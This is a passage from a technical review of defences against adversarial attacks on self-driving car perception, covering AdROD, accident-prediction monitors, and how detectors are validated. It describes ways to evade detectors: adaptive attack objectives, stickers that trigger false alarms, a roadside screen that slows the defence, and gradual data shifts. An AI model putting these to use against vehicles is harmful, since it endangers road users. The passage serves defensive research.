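To test this, the team connected the defence to a simulated car that approached a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h. The car started to brake once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short period, at least two of them consecutive. This rule guards against false signs but adds a second confirmation delay. If the car loses a sign before confirming it, three frames of waiting and three of renewed detection take about 300 milliseconds at 20 frames per second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres.

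The car always stopped before the line when there was no patch. With the patch, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. Both versions of AdROD prevented every missed stop up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the always-on version missed none, but the on-demand version occasionally missed one. At higher speeds, the sign appears in fewer frames, and AdROD can't register a disappearance until the object detector has found the sign at least once.

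Up to 35 km/h, the on-demand version left slightly more room before the line than the always-on version because it followed the sign steadily after finding it again. At 40 km/h, the initial wait used up more of the braking distance, so the always-on version left more room.

These runs assumed 20 perception updates per second, which neither version reaches on the Jetson under attack, so the researchers repeated the test with slower updates. At 20 to 30 km/h, nearly all stops remained safe. At 40 km/h with 5 to 10 updates per second, the on-demand version missed more stops, while the always-on version still missed none. For this one task, continuous protection at about five frames per second seems safer than a faster system that must first detect a disappearance.

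The rest of the driving task may not work at such a low rate. *Beyond Planning* (2026) tested an end-to-end driving network with five perception updates per second. The network's driving score collapsed when the car held each command until the next update, but barely changed when a fast control stage kept adjusting the commands between updates. A car with a slow defence would need a similar control stage.

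AdROD also raises no alarm if a patch works from the moment the sign comes into view, because the filter never has anything to track. Wu and colleagues suggest running the extra object detectors at regular intervals to cover this case. They don't claim any protection against false signs.

### What other defences cost

The same team compared the running times of several rival defences with that of the original object detector. SAC, described earlier, cuts out suspicious regions. Gradient smoothing weakens areas with strong local contrast, and ObjectSeeker runs the object detector many times with different parts of the image masked. The precision figures are for a standard photo collection. The last column gives the success rate of one patch attack on photographs of stop signs.

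| Defence | Time relative to the original | Precision on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 56.2% | 72.8% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 1.0 | 53.9% | 19.0% |
| Gradient smoothing | 1.1 | 47.2% | 52.1% |
| SAC | 5.6 | 55.8% | 72.8% |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 53.7% | 75.1% |
| AdROD, always on | 13.1 | 54.1% | 19.5% |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 55.7% | 65.1% |

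If ObjectSeeker's ratio held on the Jetson, it would take almost 1.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 19 metres. JPEG compression would take about 95 milliseconds but wouldn't weaken this attack. SAC's result is identical to that with no defence, so SAC probably failed to detect the patch.

Adversarial training looks best in this table because it adds no running time and the network was tested on the objects it was trained on. Against patches on cars, the same network let 50% to 61% of attacks through, compared with 25% to 29% for always-on AdROD.

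The ratios may not carry over to other hardware. The team expresses running times as ratios so that the comparison doesn't depend on the device, but JPEG compression ran on the main processor, while a graphics chip normally runs the object detector. On a computer with a faster graphics chip and the same main processor, compression would look relatively slower. With a larger object detector it would look relatively faster, because compression takes the same time whichever network follows.

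### Choosing a response

AdROD's alarm only starts more computation, so a false alarm uses some processing time but doesn't make the car brake. If the computation doesn't resolve the problem, the car needs a fallback.

The car can discount the camera and rely on other sensors. This suits attacks that hide a pedestrian or a vehicle, because lidar and radar can also detect those. However, the car may get updates less often. According to *All You Need for Object Detection*, lidar usually delivers 10 to 20 scans per second and radar 10 to 30 readings, compared with 30 to 60 images from a camera. The car also still needs the camera for signs and traffic lights, and a car without lidar has fewer sensors to fall back on.

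Slowing down gives the software more time. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, for one second while the detector checks further frames. Its speed drops to 43 km/h, and the distance it needs for a hard stop falls from 16.1 to 11.8 metres. If the alarm turns out to be false, the car has travelled about one metre less than it would have and can speed up again.

A full stop prevents more collisions but can leave the car stranded. *AUTOAGENTO* (2026) measured this trade-off with a system that checks each planned path against a separate description of the scene before the car follows it. The tests used rare traffic situations in the CARLA simulator, not attacks. When a path failed the check, the car either braked or looked for another way to proceed. One version first corrected the scene description, for example by comparing camera and lidar data.

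| Response to a rejected path | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Brake | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| Correct the scene description, then brake if necessary | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| Correct the scene description, then look for another way | 0.145 | 83.4% |

Braking prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes successfully. Correcting the scene description improved both results because it added missed road users and removed false ones that had caused needless stops. Driving around obstacles then let the car finish more routes but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking.

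Simpler monitors had the same difficulty. Three that only brake or reduce speed lowered the share of successful routes from 63.8% to between 46.3% and 55.6%. In one run, the car braked for a hazard and then didn't move again before time ran out. On a real road, a car stuck in a traffic lane obstructs the vehicles behind it.

The search for another way is also too slow for an emergency, because the vision-language model it uses takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre. The car has to brake before planning its way out.

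Handing control to a human only works if someone is ready to take it. A driver who has stopped watching the road has to look up and understand the scene before acting, and at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres every second. A driverless taxi would need a remote operator. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, the technical delay alone was about 500 milliseconds, or seven metres at that speed. A remote operator could easily recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it, but if an attacker blurred the camera image, the operator would see the same blurred image as the car. Remote help therefore seems better suited to a car that has already stopped.

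### When the alarm causes the danger

Hard braking after a false alarm can cause a rear-end crash. Suppose a driver is following a self-driving car at 50 km/h, 10 metres behind it. The self-driving car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the driver reacts one second later and brakes equally hard. The gap shrinks by 3 metres during that second, then by 6 metres per second. The second car hits the first about 2.2 seconds after the alarm, with a speed difference of 22 km/h.

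If the first car brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind can easily avoid a collision. The gap shrinks by one metre during the reaction time and by another half metre if the driver then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A mild first response therefore makes false alarms much less dangerous, but it lengthens the stopping distance when the hazard is real.

Attackers can exploit the alarm too, since a sticker that triggers it could make a car brake. Designing such a sticker may be easier than making an object detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, because it doesn't have to produce any particular wrong answer.

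With AdROD, deliberately triggering an alarm would slow the computer down. A roadside screen could repeatedly show an object and then abruptly remove it. The random object detectors would search for the missing object, and the software could run all ten before stopping. That could cut the frame rate from about 69 to about 5 frames per second during the search.

Waiting longer to confirm an alarm reduces false alarms but can also suppress a correct one. In the *AUTOAGENTO* tests, one monitor slowed the car only if the driving network looked uncertain in three consecutive updates. In one run, the network was briefly uncertain as the car approached a pedestrian, but not for three updates in a row, so the monitor did not slow the car, and the car hit the pedestrian. A system can avoid some of this trade-off by setting a separate threshold for each response, so that a single suspicious frame starts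 extra checks and only a persistent problem leads to hard braking.

### Predicting the accident instead of the attack

Some monitors estimate whether the car is about to fail, whatever the cause. They should therefore raise an alarm for a dangerous fault even if nobody tampered with anything, but not for an attack that has no effect on the driving.

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, look at which parts of the image influence a steering network. For an image $x$ and a network $f$, they calculate how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle. They average this over 20 copies of the image with random noise added:

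$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,(x + \text{noise}_i)$$

The result is an attention map. In normal driving, the map is brightest along the edges of the lane. Before a failure, the bright areas often spread to the background. ThirdEye scores each map by its average brightness, its average change since the previous map, or the error of an autoencoder that learned to rebuild normal maps. It then compares the highest score in each second of driving with a threshold that should give a 5% false positive rate in normal conditions.

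The researchers tested ThirdEye on 349 failures of a simulated car that drove around a track at 30 mph. Some failures came from rain, snow, fog or darkness, but most came from steering networks deliberately trained with faults. The version based on changes between attention maps predicted 98% of the failures three seconds ahead. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that rebuilds the camera image, predicted 75%. In one example, a faulty network missed a right-hand bend in perfect weather. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds before the car left the road, while SelfOracle reacted only once the car was on the grass and the view looked unfamiliar.

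Only 44% of ThirdEye's warnings were correct. The paper is inconsistent about whether the false alarms in this figure come from normal or disturbed driving. Even at the intended 5% rate, ThirdEye would raise a false alarm in one of every 20 seconds under normal conditions, so a warning at this threshold could trigger an extra check but not the brakes. Computing 20 gradients for every frame also takes a lot of computation, and Stocco and colleagues give no running time. An adversarial patch might change the attention map by attracting attention, but none of the 349 failures involved an attack.

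Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, monitor a modular driving system and don't use the images at all. Their monitor reads the messages between modules, which contain the detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's own planned path and its control commands. A small network with about 25,000 parameters combines the last five sets of messages, recorded 20 times per second, and estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. Training labels a moment as unsafe if

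$$0 < \tau_{\text{collision}} - \tau_t \le 3\ \text{seconds}$$

where $\tau_t$ is the current time and $\tau_{\text{collision}}$ the time of the crash.

The monitor takes 2.49 milliseconds to run on a server processor. The team tested it on Baidu's Apollo driving system in CARLA, with cars cutting in on a highway and crossing traffic at a junction. At a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, it raised an alarm before all 25 highway collisions and 98 of 99 junction collisions. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision on the highway and 2.8 seconds before it at the junction.

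At 50 km/h, a car needs about 20 metres to stop after a warning if its brakes take 270 milliseconds to respond. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds, so a warning 2.8 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle is early enough. At the junction, a simple rule based on the time to collision gave only 1.1 seconds of warning, which would be too late.

The highway result is weaker than it looks. A precision of 37.3% means the monitor also raised an alarm in about 42 of the 50 runs that ended safely. Requiring three consecutive alarms lowers that number only to about 39. The median warning also came before the three-second period that the team defines as unsafe, so the first alarm in at least half of the collisions would count as false by that definition. Some of these may have been random alarms in runs that happened to end in a crash. At the junction, with the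 same three-alarm requirement, the monitor flagged 92% of the collisions but also about 18 of the 33 safe runs.

EvoEye looks for simulated situations in which its current monitor makes large errors, varies them, runs the variations and retrains the monitor on the results. After six hours of this, at the same 5% setting, the monitor recognised 31% of the unsafe highway moments it had previously missed and 48% of those at the junction. Retraining on random new situations gave 14% and 39%.

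Cheng and colleagues didn't test any attacks, and a successful hiding attack could defeat this kind of monitor. If a patch hides a pedestrian from the object detector, the monitor gets no sign of danger unless the detector still picks up the pedestrian in some frames or another sensor reports them. The monitor should do better against an attack that makes the planned path jump around, as repeated blurring might.

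An independent view of the scene would help with hidden objects. When *AUTOAGENTO* replaced its system's corrected scene description with perfect information from the simulator, the share of successful routes rose from 83.4% to 90.3%. The rules for judging a path stayed the same, so the improvement came from knowing what was on the road.

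## Attackers who know the detector

An attack detector's true positive rate is the share of attacked images it flags in a test set that researchers made. An attacker who knows the detector can design an image to evade it, and needs only one that works. Suppose a million alterations to a frame would each hide a pedestrian from the object detector, and the attack detector flags 99.9% of them. The remaining 1,000 would hide the pedestrian without raising an alarm.

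An adaptive attacker looks for one of these by including the anomaly score in the goal of the attack:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x') - \zeta\, a(x')$$

Here $L$ measures the network's error on the altered image $x'$, $a$ is the anomaly score, and $\zeta$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to passing the detector. *GeoDetect* (2026) presents a detector for networks that process images and text together, and tests it against an attack of this form. The attacker knew the network, the type of detector and its calibration rule, but not the clean images that the detector would compare each new image with.

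An attacker can know the driving network without knowing the detector. In the main tests by Chen and colleagues, the attacker has full access to a perception network's weights but does not try to keep the two networks' outputs consistent.

### Earlier detectors that failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detection methods they examined, which came from seven papers. The methods relied on properties that seemed to distinguish adversarial images from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner concluded that these properties are not intrinsic to adversarial images, so an attacker can produce adversarial images that lack them.

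The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that a stronger attack later broke feature squeezing too. It also summarises Carlini and Wagner's advice to developers, which includes testing with strong attacks and on more than handwritten digits, and reporting both true and false positive rates.

Many developers then began to run their own adaptive tests, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences whose developers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. A developer's failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that nobody else can.

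Two driving studies from 2026 tested adaptive attacks. Chen and colleagues tested one on their detector, and Wu and colleagues tested several on AdROD, the defence that runs randomly varied object detectors. Sahu and colleagues state that their 2026 study of AD² assumes attackers who don't know about the detector.

Even an attack that just makes smaller changes can escape detection. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies attackers who send false data to cars that share what their sensors perceive. An existing defence called CAD detected 14% to 73% of the basic attacks but only 5% to 13% of a version that moved an object's reported position slightly in each frame. A shift of half a metre per frame added up to a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which led to an average error of roughly 3 to 5 metres in the predicted path. These attacks don't use camera images, but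 a camera detector that looks for sudden jumps could have the same weakness.

### From a strong detector to a strong classifier

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a very good detector could be converted into a very good classifier. Robust classifiers are known to be hard to build, so this result offers a way to judge a detection claim without attacking the detector.

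The proof treats a classifier and its detector as one system $f$, which either returns a label for an image or rejects it. Take a clean image $x$ with the correct label $y$. The system is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it meets two conditions:

- It returns $y$ for $x$ itself.
- For every altered image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, it either returns $y$ or rejects the image.

Without the first condition, a system that rejected everything would count as perfectly robust.

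Tramèr uses $f$ to build a classifier $g$ that always returns a label. When $g$ receives an image $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have altered, it takes these steps:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If $f$ accepts the image, return its label.
2. If $f$ rejects it, search all the images within distance $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

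Suppose $f$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$, and the attacker has moved the image by at most $\epsilon/2$. Then $g$ always returns the correct label $y$. The proof has one step for each way in which $g$ can reach an answer:

- If $f$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the label must be $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$.
- If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$ and the search finds an accepted image $x'$, then $x'$ is also close enough to $x$ for the guarantee to apply:

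$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Since $f$ accepts $x'$, its label must be $y$. The search always finds an image that $f$ accepts, because $f$ accepts the clean image $x$, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. So $g$ never outputs a guess.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since neither 001 nor 011 is valid, but can correct only one. With two flips, 000 can become 011, which is closer to 111, so the receiver would correct it to the wrong message.

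Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy on clean images can be much lower than the classifier's.

### Why nobody runs the search

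The classifier $g$ is a theoretical construction used in the proof. A small colour photograph of the kind used in these tests has 3,072 pixel values. If each can change by up to 4 steps in either direction, giving nine possible values, the number of images to search has more than 2,900 digits. An optimisation program could search for an accepted image without trying them all, and if it found one, the proof would guarantee the label. But $f$ is a neural network, and no known method reliably finds such an image whenever one exists.

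Tramèr argues that a detector that implies a robust classifier is suspicious even if the classifier would be impossibly slow, because researchers don't know how to use unlimited computing time to make classifiers robust. The obstacle seems to be training data. On the small photographs, adversarial training reaches 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the training images but does much worse on new ones. The conversion from $f$ to $g$ needs no extra training data, so a strong detection claim implies a solution to this problem, which classifier researchers have been unable to solve.

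Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that a defence which does additional computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. Their proof concerns generative tasks and depends on several cryptographic assumptions, so it doesn't show that extra computation would make an image classifier robust.

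*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines rejection with transduction, in which the defender adapts the model to the unlabelled test inputs. The paper shows that this combination can reduce the training data needed for robustness. To use this method, a car would have to adapt its model while driving, which would be difficult within 50 milliseconds.

### Checking published claims

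To apply the theorem, Tramèr needed each detector's robust accuracy, the share of clean images on which the combined system is robust. Few papers report it, but their error rates give a lower limit:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate} + \text{classifier's error rate})$$

One detector for small photographs had a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 19%, and its classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images. Together, the two should therefore have a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, a classifier should then exist with 56% accuracy against attacks half as large, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

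He checked 14 published detectors this way, and the results of 12 implied classifiers much better than the best available. Feature squeezing, one of the 12, implied an accuracy of 67% on ImageNet, compared with 54% for an existing classifier. The most extreme claim was that a detector for handwritten digits could withstand changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could turn one digit into another.

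Such a result means that either the detector's developers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or their claim is wrong. Tramèr considers the second more likely, because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. The theorem doesn't set an upper limit on detection, and it doesn't contradict modest claims about a detector.

The check is harder to apply to driving detectors because an AUC alone doesn't give the error rates at one threshold, and an object detector returns many boxes instead of one label. It still gives a rough idea of what a detection claim would imply. Chen and colleagues' perception networks fail almost completely at a perturbation bound of 16/255. If their detector caught nearly every possible attack of that size, with few false alarms, one would expect a slow version of the system to perceive scenes correctly under any attack of 8/255.

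### The limits of a roadside attacker

Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover an attacker with a sticker, who can't set every pixel value and doesn't control the camera's distance or the light. Researchers usually measure a patch by the size of the connected area it covers, and under that measure the second step of the proof fails. If $x$ and $\hat{x}$ differ by one patch, and $\hat{x}$ and $x'$ differ by another, then $x$ and $x'$ may differ by two patches far apart, and a guarantee against one patch doesn't apply. Counting patches of a fixed size would restore a weaker form of the argument, in which a system that withstands any two patches yields a classifier that withstands any one.

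In theory, physical limits make a high score for a patch detector less suspicious, but they don't make adaptive attacks impossible. An attacker can optimise a patch over many random sizes, positions, lighting conditions and backgrounds so that it works in most of them. How well the patch works depends partly on which conditions the attacker includes. Wu and colleagues' printed patch always worked between 8 and 4 metres, but at closer range it hid the stop sign in only 46% of frames. They attribute this to having few such close views during optimisation.

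Unfavourable lighting also weakened the patch without disabling it. In simulation at 40 km/h, the researchers shifted the patch's lightness towards that of its surroundings. At 60% of the full shift, an undefended car missed more than half of its stops, and at the full shift it missed more than 10%.

These results concern attacks on the object detector alone. Having to evade an attack detector as well can make an attack much harder. Gradient smoothing, for example, acts only on strong local contrast, so an attacker can avoid it with a smooth-textured patch. Wu and colleagues digitally added both high-contrast and smooth-textured patches to photographs of stop signs.

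| Attack success | Ordinary patch | Smooth patch |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.8% | 37.5% |
| Gradient smoothing | 52.1% | 41.4% |

Smoothing gave no protection against the smooth patch, but the ordinary patch worked better even with smoothing. In road tests of PercepGuard, attacks designed to evade it also usually failed to change the object's label. These tests show that physical conditions make adaptive attacks harder, but not that such conditions protect a particular detector from a more skilful attacker.

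### Imprecise sound and radio waves

Sahu and colleagues make a similar argument for leaving adaptive attacks on AD² untested. They say an attacker would need very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns, which are difficult to produce amid environmental noise and background electromagnetic waves. Their driving results offer a little indirect support. Stronger simulated interference didn't consistently make the car drive worse, and they suggest the effect depended on whether the coloured strips happened to cover important parts of the image. An attacker who can't control where the strips appear would struggle to shape them to evade a detector.

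The argument is untested, because no experiment measured how precise such an attack would have to be. It also doesn't apply to ghost objects, AD²'s third type of attack, since an attacker who alters digital images can set exact pixel values.

Even without precise control of the sound waves, an attacker can vary settings such as the signal's strength, duration and timing. A weaker blur might look normal to AD² and still disturb the driving. Sahu and colleagues could test this in their simulator by varying the blur and recording which settings cause a collision without an alarm.

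### Random choices at run time

AdROD's threat model is an attacker who knows the whole defence except the random numbers that the car draws while driving. But the attacker may not need those numbers, since a patch that works against most possible versions of the defence is enough.

Randomness protects better when the versions fail on different attacks. If a patch fools each of ten object detectors with probability 0.9, independently, it fools all ten 35% of the time. If the probability is 0.5, it fools all ten 0.1% of the time. AdROD's versions all derive from the same original network, so their failures are unlikely to be fully independent. The 2019 review summarises Carlini and Wagner's advice as saying that randomness can increase the distortion an attacker needs, which is less than full protection.

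Unlike Sahu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues tested their assumption. They optimised patches against the original object detector and either two or ten random versions of it, then ran them against the always-on form of AdROD with new random numbers. The unadapted patch had succeeded in 19.5% of the stop-sign photographs with AdROD and 72.8% without a defence.

| What the attacker has besides the original object detector | AdROD, 2 versions | AdROD, 10 versions | No defence, 2 versions | No defence, 10 versions |
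|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions the car used earlier | 24.1% | 18.4% | 62.5% | 32.6% |
| The program that generates versions | 25.7% | 15.3% | 62.1% | 22.2% |
| Both | 24.5% | 16.9% | 62.8% | 23.4% |

Knowledge of the defence raised the success rate to 25.7% at most, so randomness was still an effective defence in this test. However, the attacks appear not to have been the strongest possible. An attacker with both kinds of information could reuse the patch that succeeded 25.7% of the time, yet the success rate in that row is lower. Optimising against ten versions produced weaker patches, even against the undefended network, although it should prepare a patch better for a car that runs ten. Wu and colleagues explain that it is harder to find one patch that hides an object from more networks. A longer or better search might find such a patch.

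They also tried an attack on the way AdROD combines its results. The always-on form keeps some low-confidence boxes if the random object detectors disagree strongly about them, because disagreement often indicates a hidden object. The attack therefore tried to make the versions agree:

$$L = L_{\text{hide}} + \alpha\, \mathrm{Var}(o_1, \dots, o_S)$$

The attacker minimises $L$, whose first term is small when the patch hides the object. Here $o_i$ is version $i$'s score for whether an object is present. Every weight $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 100 made the patch less successful against AdROD than leaving out the term that $\alpha$ multiplies. The researchers conclude that the two aims conflict. But the attack used only $S = 2$ versions, which gives a poor estimate of the disagreement among ten.

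Tramèr notes that defences based on randomness are notoriously hard to evaluate, so independent attacks on AdROD would be valuable. The adaptive tests also leave out AdROD's on-demand form. In that form, a patch that hides the sign from the first view onward never triggers the random versions, so the attacker does not need to guess any random numbers. Wu and colleagues consider this continuous hiding difficult in practice, and their printed patch did not achieve it.

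### Proofs that cover every strategy

Certified methods such as PatchCleanser avoid the problem of weak test attacks because their proofs cover every attack within their assumptions. The accuracy they guarantee is much lower than most detection scores. Tramèr cites a certified detector for small photographs with 37% robust accuracy at a perturbation bound of 8/255. A certified classifier reached 39% at half that bound, so the two results fit his theorem closely. With both bounds doubled, the detector reached 32% and the classifier 33%.

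A certified method can also perform poorly on the objects an attacker would choose. Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker's masking was less effective when the patch overlapped its target. A rectangular patch on a person succeeded in 68.5% of images without a defence and in 52.4% with ObjectSeeker. This result is consistent with the method's proof, which certifies only some objects.

Attackers can also violate the assumptions behind a defence. Wu and colleagues cite DorPatch, a 2024 attack that distributes its pattern over the target to evade certified defences.

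## How detectors are validated

Most detectors have no formal proof that they work, so the case for using one in a car depends on tests with recorded images, in simulators, on closed courses and in ordinary traffic.

### From recorded images to ordinary traffic

The easiest test is to run the detector over a stored collection of normal and attacked images. Researchers can check thousands of frames this way, and others can repeat the test if the images are public. Chen and colleagues published their attacked versions of the BDD100K driving scenes so other teams could compare detectors on them. Such collections are scarce. In a review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues class 115 as work on defences and only 10 as datasets.

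When a detector is tested on recorded video, its alarms can't change how the car drives. If an alarm would have made the car brake at frame 40, every later frame shows a drive that would no longer have happened. The test therefore measures how often the detector is right, but not whether it prevents a collision.

In a closed-loop simulation, the alarm can change what happens next, and researchers can run as many crashes as they need. But simulated images may differ from real ones. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) avoided the CARLA simulator for this reason, since the driving models to be tested had learned from real images. The difference may matter even more for an attack detector, which often relies on small irregularities in the pixels. Some newer simulators, such as NeuroNCAP and HUGSIM, rebuild recorded streets in 3D for the car to drive through. Software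 still generates every camera image, though, so a detector might respond to traces of the reconstruction instead of the attack.

Closed-course tests use a real camera, computer and brakes under real light. Sahu and colleagues left real-vehicle tests for later because such tests are expensive and it is hard to cover many situations. The small number of runs also limits what these tests can show. PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves as its label implies, caught 43 of 45 attacks (96%) in road tests. Even if all the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 85% to 99.5%.

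Ordinary traffic gives the best evidence on false alarms. A manufacturer can run a detector on a fleet of cars and log every alarm without changing how the cars drive. After thousands of hours, the log will include weather, roadworks and advertisements that no test designer thought of. The log can't show what share of attacks the detector catches, because the fleet will encounter few or none. It also can't show how other drivers would react to a car that brakes after a false alarm.

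The table gives the most realistic test of each main detector in the studies described so far.

| Detector | Most realistic test | Did an alarm change the driving? |
|---|---|---|
| AD² | Recorded images from CARLA | No |
| NAPGuard and NutNet | Photographs of printed patches | No |
| Autoencoder and data description | Closed-loop simulation | No, each run ended at the alarm |
| Radial basis network | One-tenth-scale car on a track | Yes, the car stopped |
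| VisionGuard | Video filmed from a moving car | No |
| PatchCleanser | Recorded photographs | No |
| Comparison of edges | Recorded street images | No |
| Comparison of boxes and outlines | Test car approaching a printed stop sign | No, the software only logged the alert |
| PercepGuard | Video filmed from a car behind a screen | No |
| AdROD | Closed-loop simulation and video from vehicles | Yes, in simulation |

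None of these studies measured false alarms across a fleet in ordinary traffic, although manufacturers may have done so without publishing the results. Chen and Wang (2025) tested the monitor they describe in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* only in simulation, even though Volvo supported its development.

### A sound test protocol

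Developers should assign each drive, and preferably each city, entirely to training, calibration or testing, so that the test set contains no near-copies of training frames. They should choose the threshold using the calibration drives and keep it fixed during the test. Chen and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to whoever builds the detector into a car.

A detector can have an excellent AUC and still be useless at the low false positive rates a car needs. Suppose one normal frame in a thousand shows strong glare and scores higher than every attacked frame, while all other normal frames score lower. The AUC is 0.999. But at 20 frames per second, any threshold low enough to catch an attack also produces 72 false alarms an hour, and raising it enough to prevent them makes the detector miss every attack.

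The test should also include attacks that the detector was not trained on. Developers can leave each type of attack out of training in turn and report the worst result as well as the average.

Normal frames need as much care. Chen and Wang's monitor picked out pictures of animals as unlike its street scenes, but a dirty lens is a much harder case. A good test set contains many hard negatives, which are normal frames that a detector could easily mistake for attacks. Examples are fog, low sun, mud on the lens, worn signs and bold advertisements. Developers should report the false positive rate $f_c$ for each condition $c$ and weight it by the share $w_c$ of driving that takes place in that condition:

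$$f = \sum_c w_c f_c$$

If a detector wrongly flags 0.01% of clear frames and 5% of foggy ones, and fog makes up 2% of driving, its overall false-alarm rate is 0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.11%. Fog causes about nine in ten of the false alarms, and a test without fog would underestimate the rate by a factor of 11.

Once the detector is final, an adaptive attacker should try to evade it, preferably from an independent team that knows the design in full.

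Timing tests should use the computer that will go into the car, with the driving system running. The slowest checks matter more than the average. At 20 checks a second, a detector that finishes 99.9% of them within 50 milliseconds is still late 72 times an hour. Processing many images in one batch can make a detector look faster than it would be in a car, where frames arrive one at a time.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose scoring defences on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and efficient use of resources, and apply these criteria to 30 methods. The criteria are sensible for choosing between methods, but none directly measures false alarms or collisions.

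### Measuring the effect on driving

To find out whether a detector makes driving safer, researchers need to run the same routes with and without the attack, and in each case with and without the detector. The runs with the detector but no attack show the problems that false alarms cause, such as needless stops. The runs with neither show how often the car crashes anyway.

Each condition also needs many runs. If an attack causes a collision in 30% of runs and the detector reduces this to 10%, researchers need about 62 runs with the detector and 62 without it for an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the 5% significance level. Sahu and colleagues report only one run per setting.

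Theodoridis and colleagues offer a way to measure effects on driving with real images. They took 3,228 scenes from one collection of driving data and 1,045 from another, and inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into the vehicle's path. The object appears consistently in every camera view and earlier frame, and all pixels outside the object and its shadow stay the same. The researchers then compared the driving model's plan for the original scene, $y^O$, with its plan for the edited scene, $y^E$:

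$$\Delta M = M(y^E; S^E) - M(y^O; S^E)$$

$M$ is a safety measure, such as whether the plan avoids a collision. Both plans are scored in the edited scene $S^E$, so the difference measures how much safer the car is when it reacts to the object.

The tested models reacted surprisingly little to the objects, even though an ordinary object detector found them in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images. The best result for a pedestrian came from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, when it was two seconds from reaching someone standing in its path. When the pedestrian was visible, its share of safe plans rose by 36 percentage points, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. A defence that restores a hidden pedestrian to the car's view may therefore prevent few collisions if the driving model doesn't brake for visible pedestrians either.

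Alpamayo 1.5 improved by only 18 points in the same situation on the other collection. It received images from fewer cameras there, and the frames were half a second apart instead of a tenth. The scenes also differed, so the camera set-up may explain only part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that real images can give misleading results if they don't match the car's own cameras.

Researchers could adapt this method to attacks by inserting a patch instead of a pedestrian, then measuring how much the patch worsens the plan and whether the detector flags the patches that worsen it most. The test still wouldn't be closed-loop, because the car never carries out the four-second plan.

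### What a test without false alarms can show

AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples. If a detector wrongly flags each normal frame with probability $p$, independently, the chance of no false alarm in $n$ frames is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,780 samples, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 0.17%. A car that checks 20 frames per second checks 72,000 an hour, so the result is compatible with about 120 false alarms an hour. AD² may do far better, but 1,780 frames would last only 89 seconds at that rate, which is too short a test to show it.

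The evidence is probably weaker still. Sahu and colleagues built each sample from clean or attacked images at two successive time steps, and their sample counts exactly match ten combinations for each of 445 moments. The later step is clean in four of the ten, which gives the 1,780 normal samples, but the earlier step is attacked in three of those four. Only 445 normal samples would then have two clean steps, as nearly all samples in ordinary driving do. With 445 samples, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises to 0.67%, or about 480 false alarms an hour.

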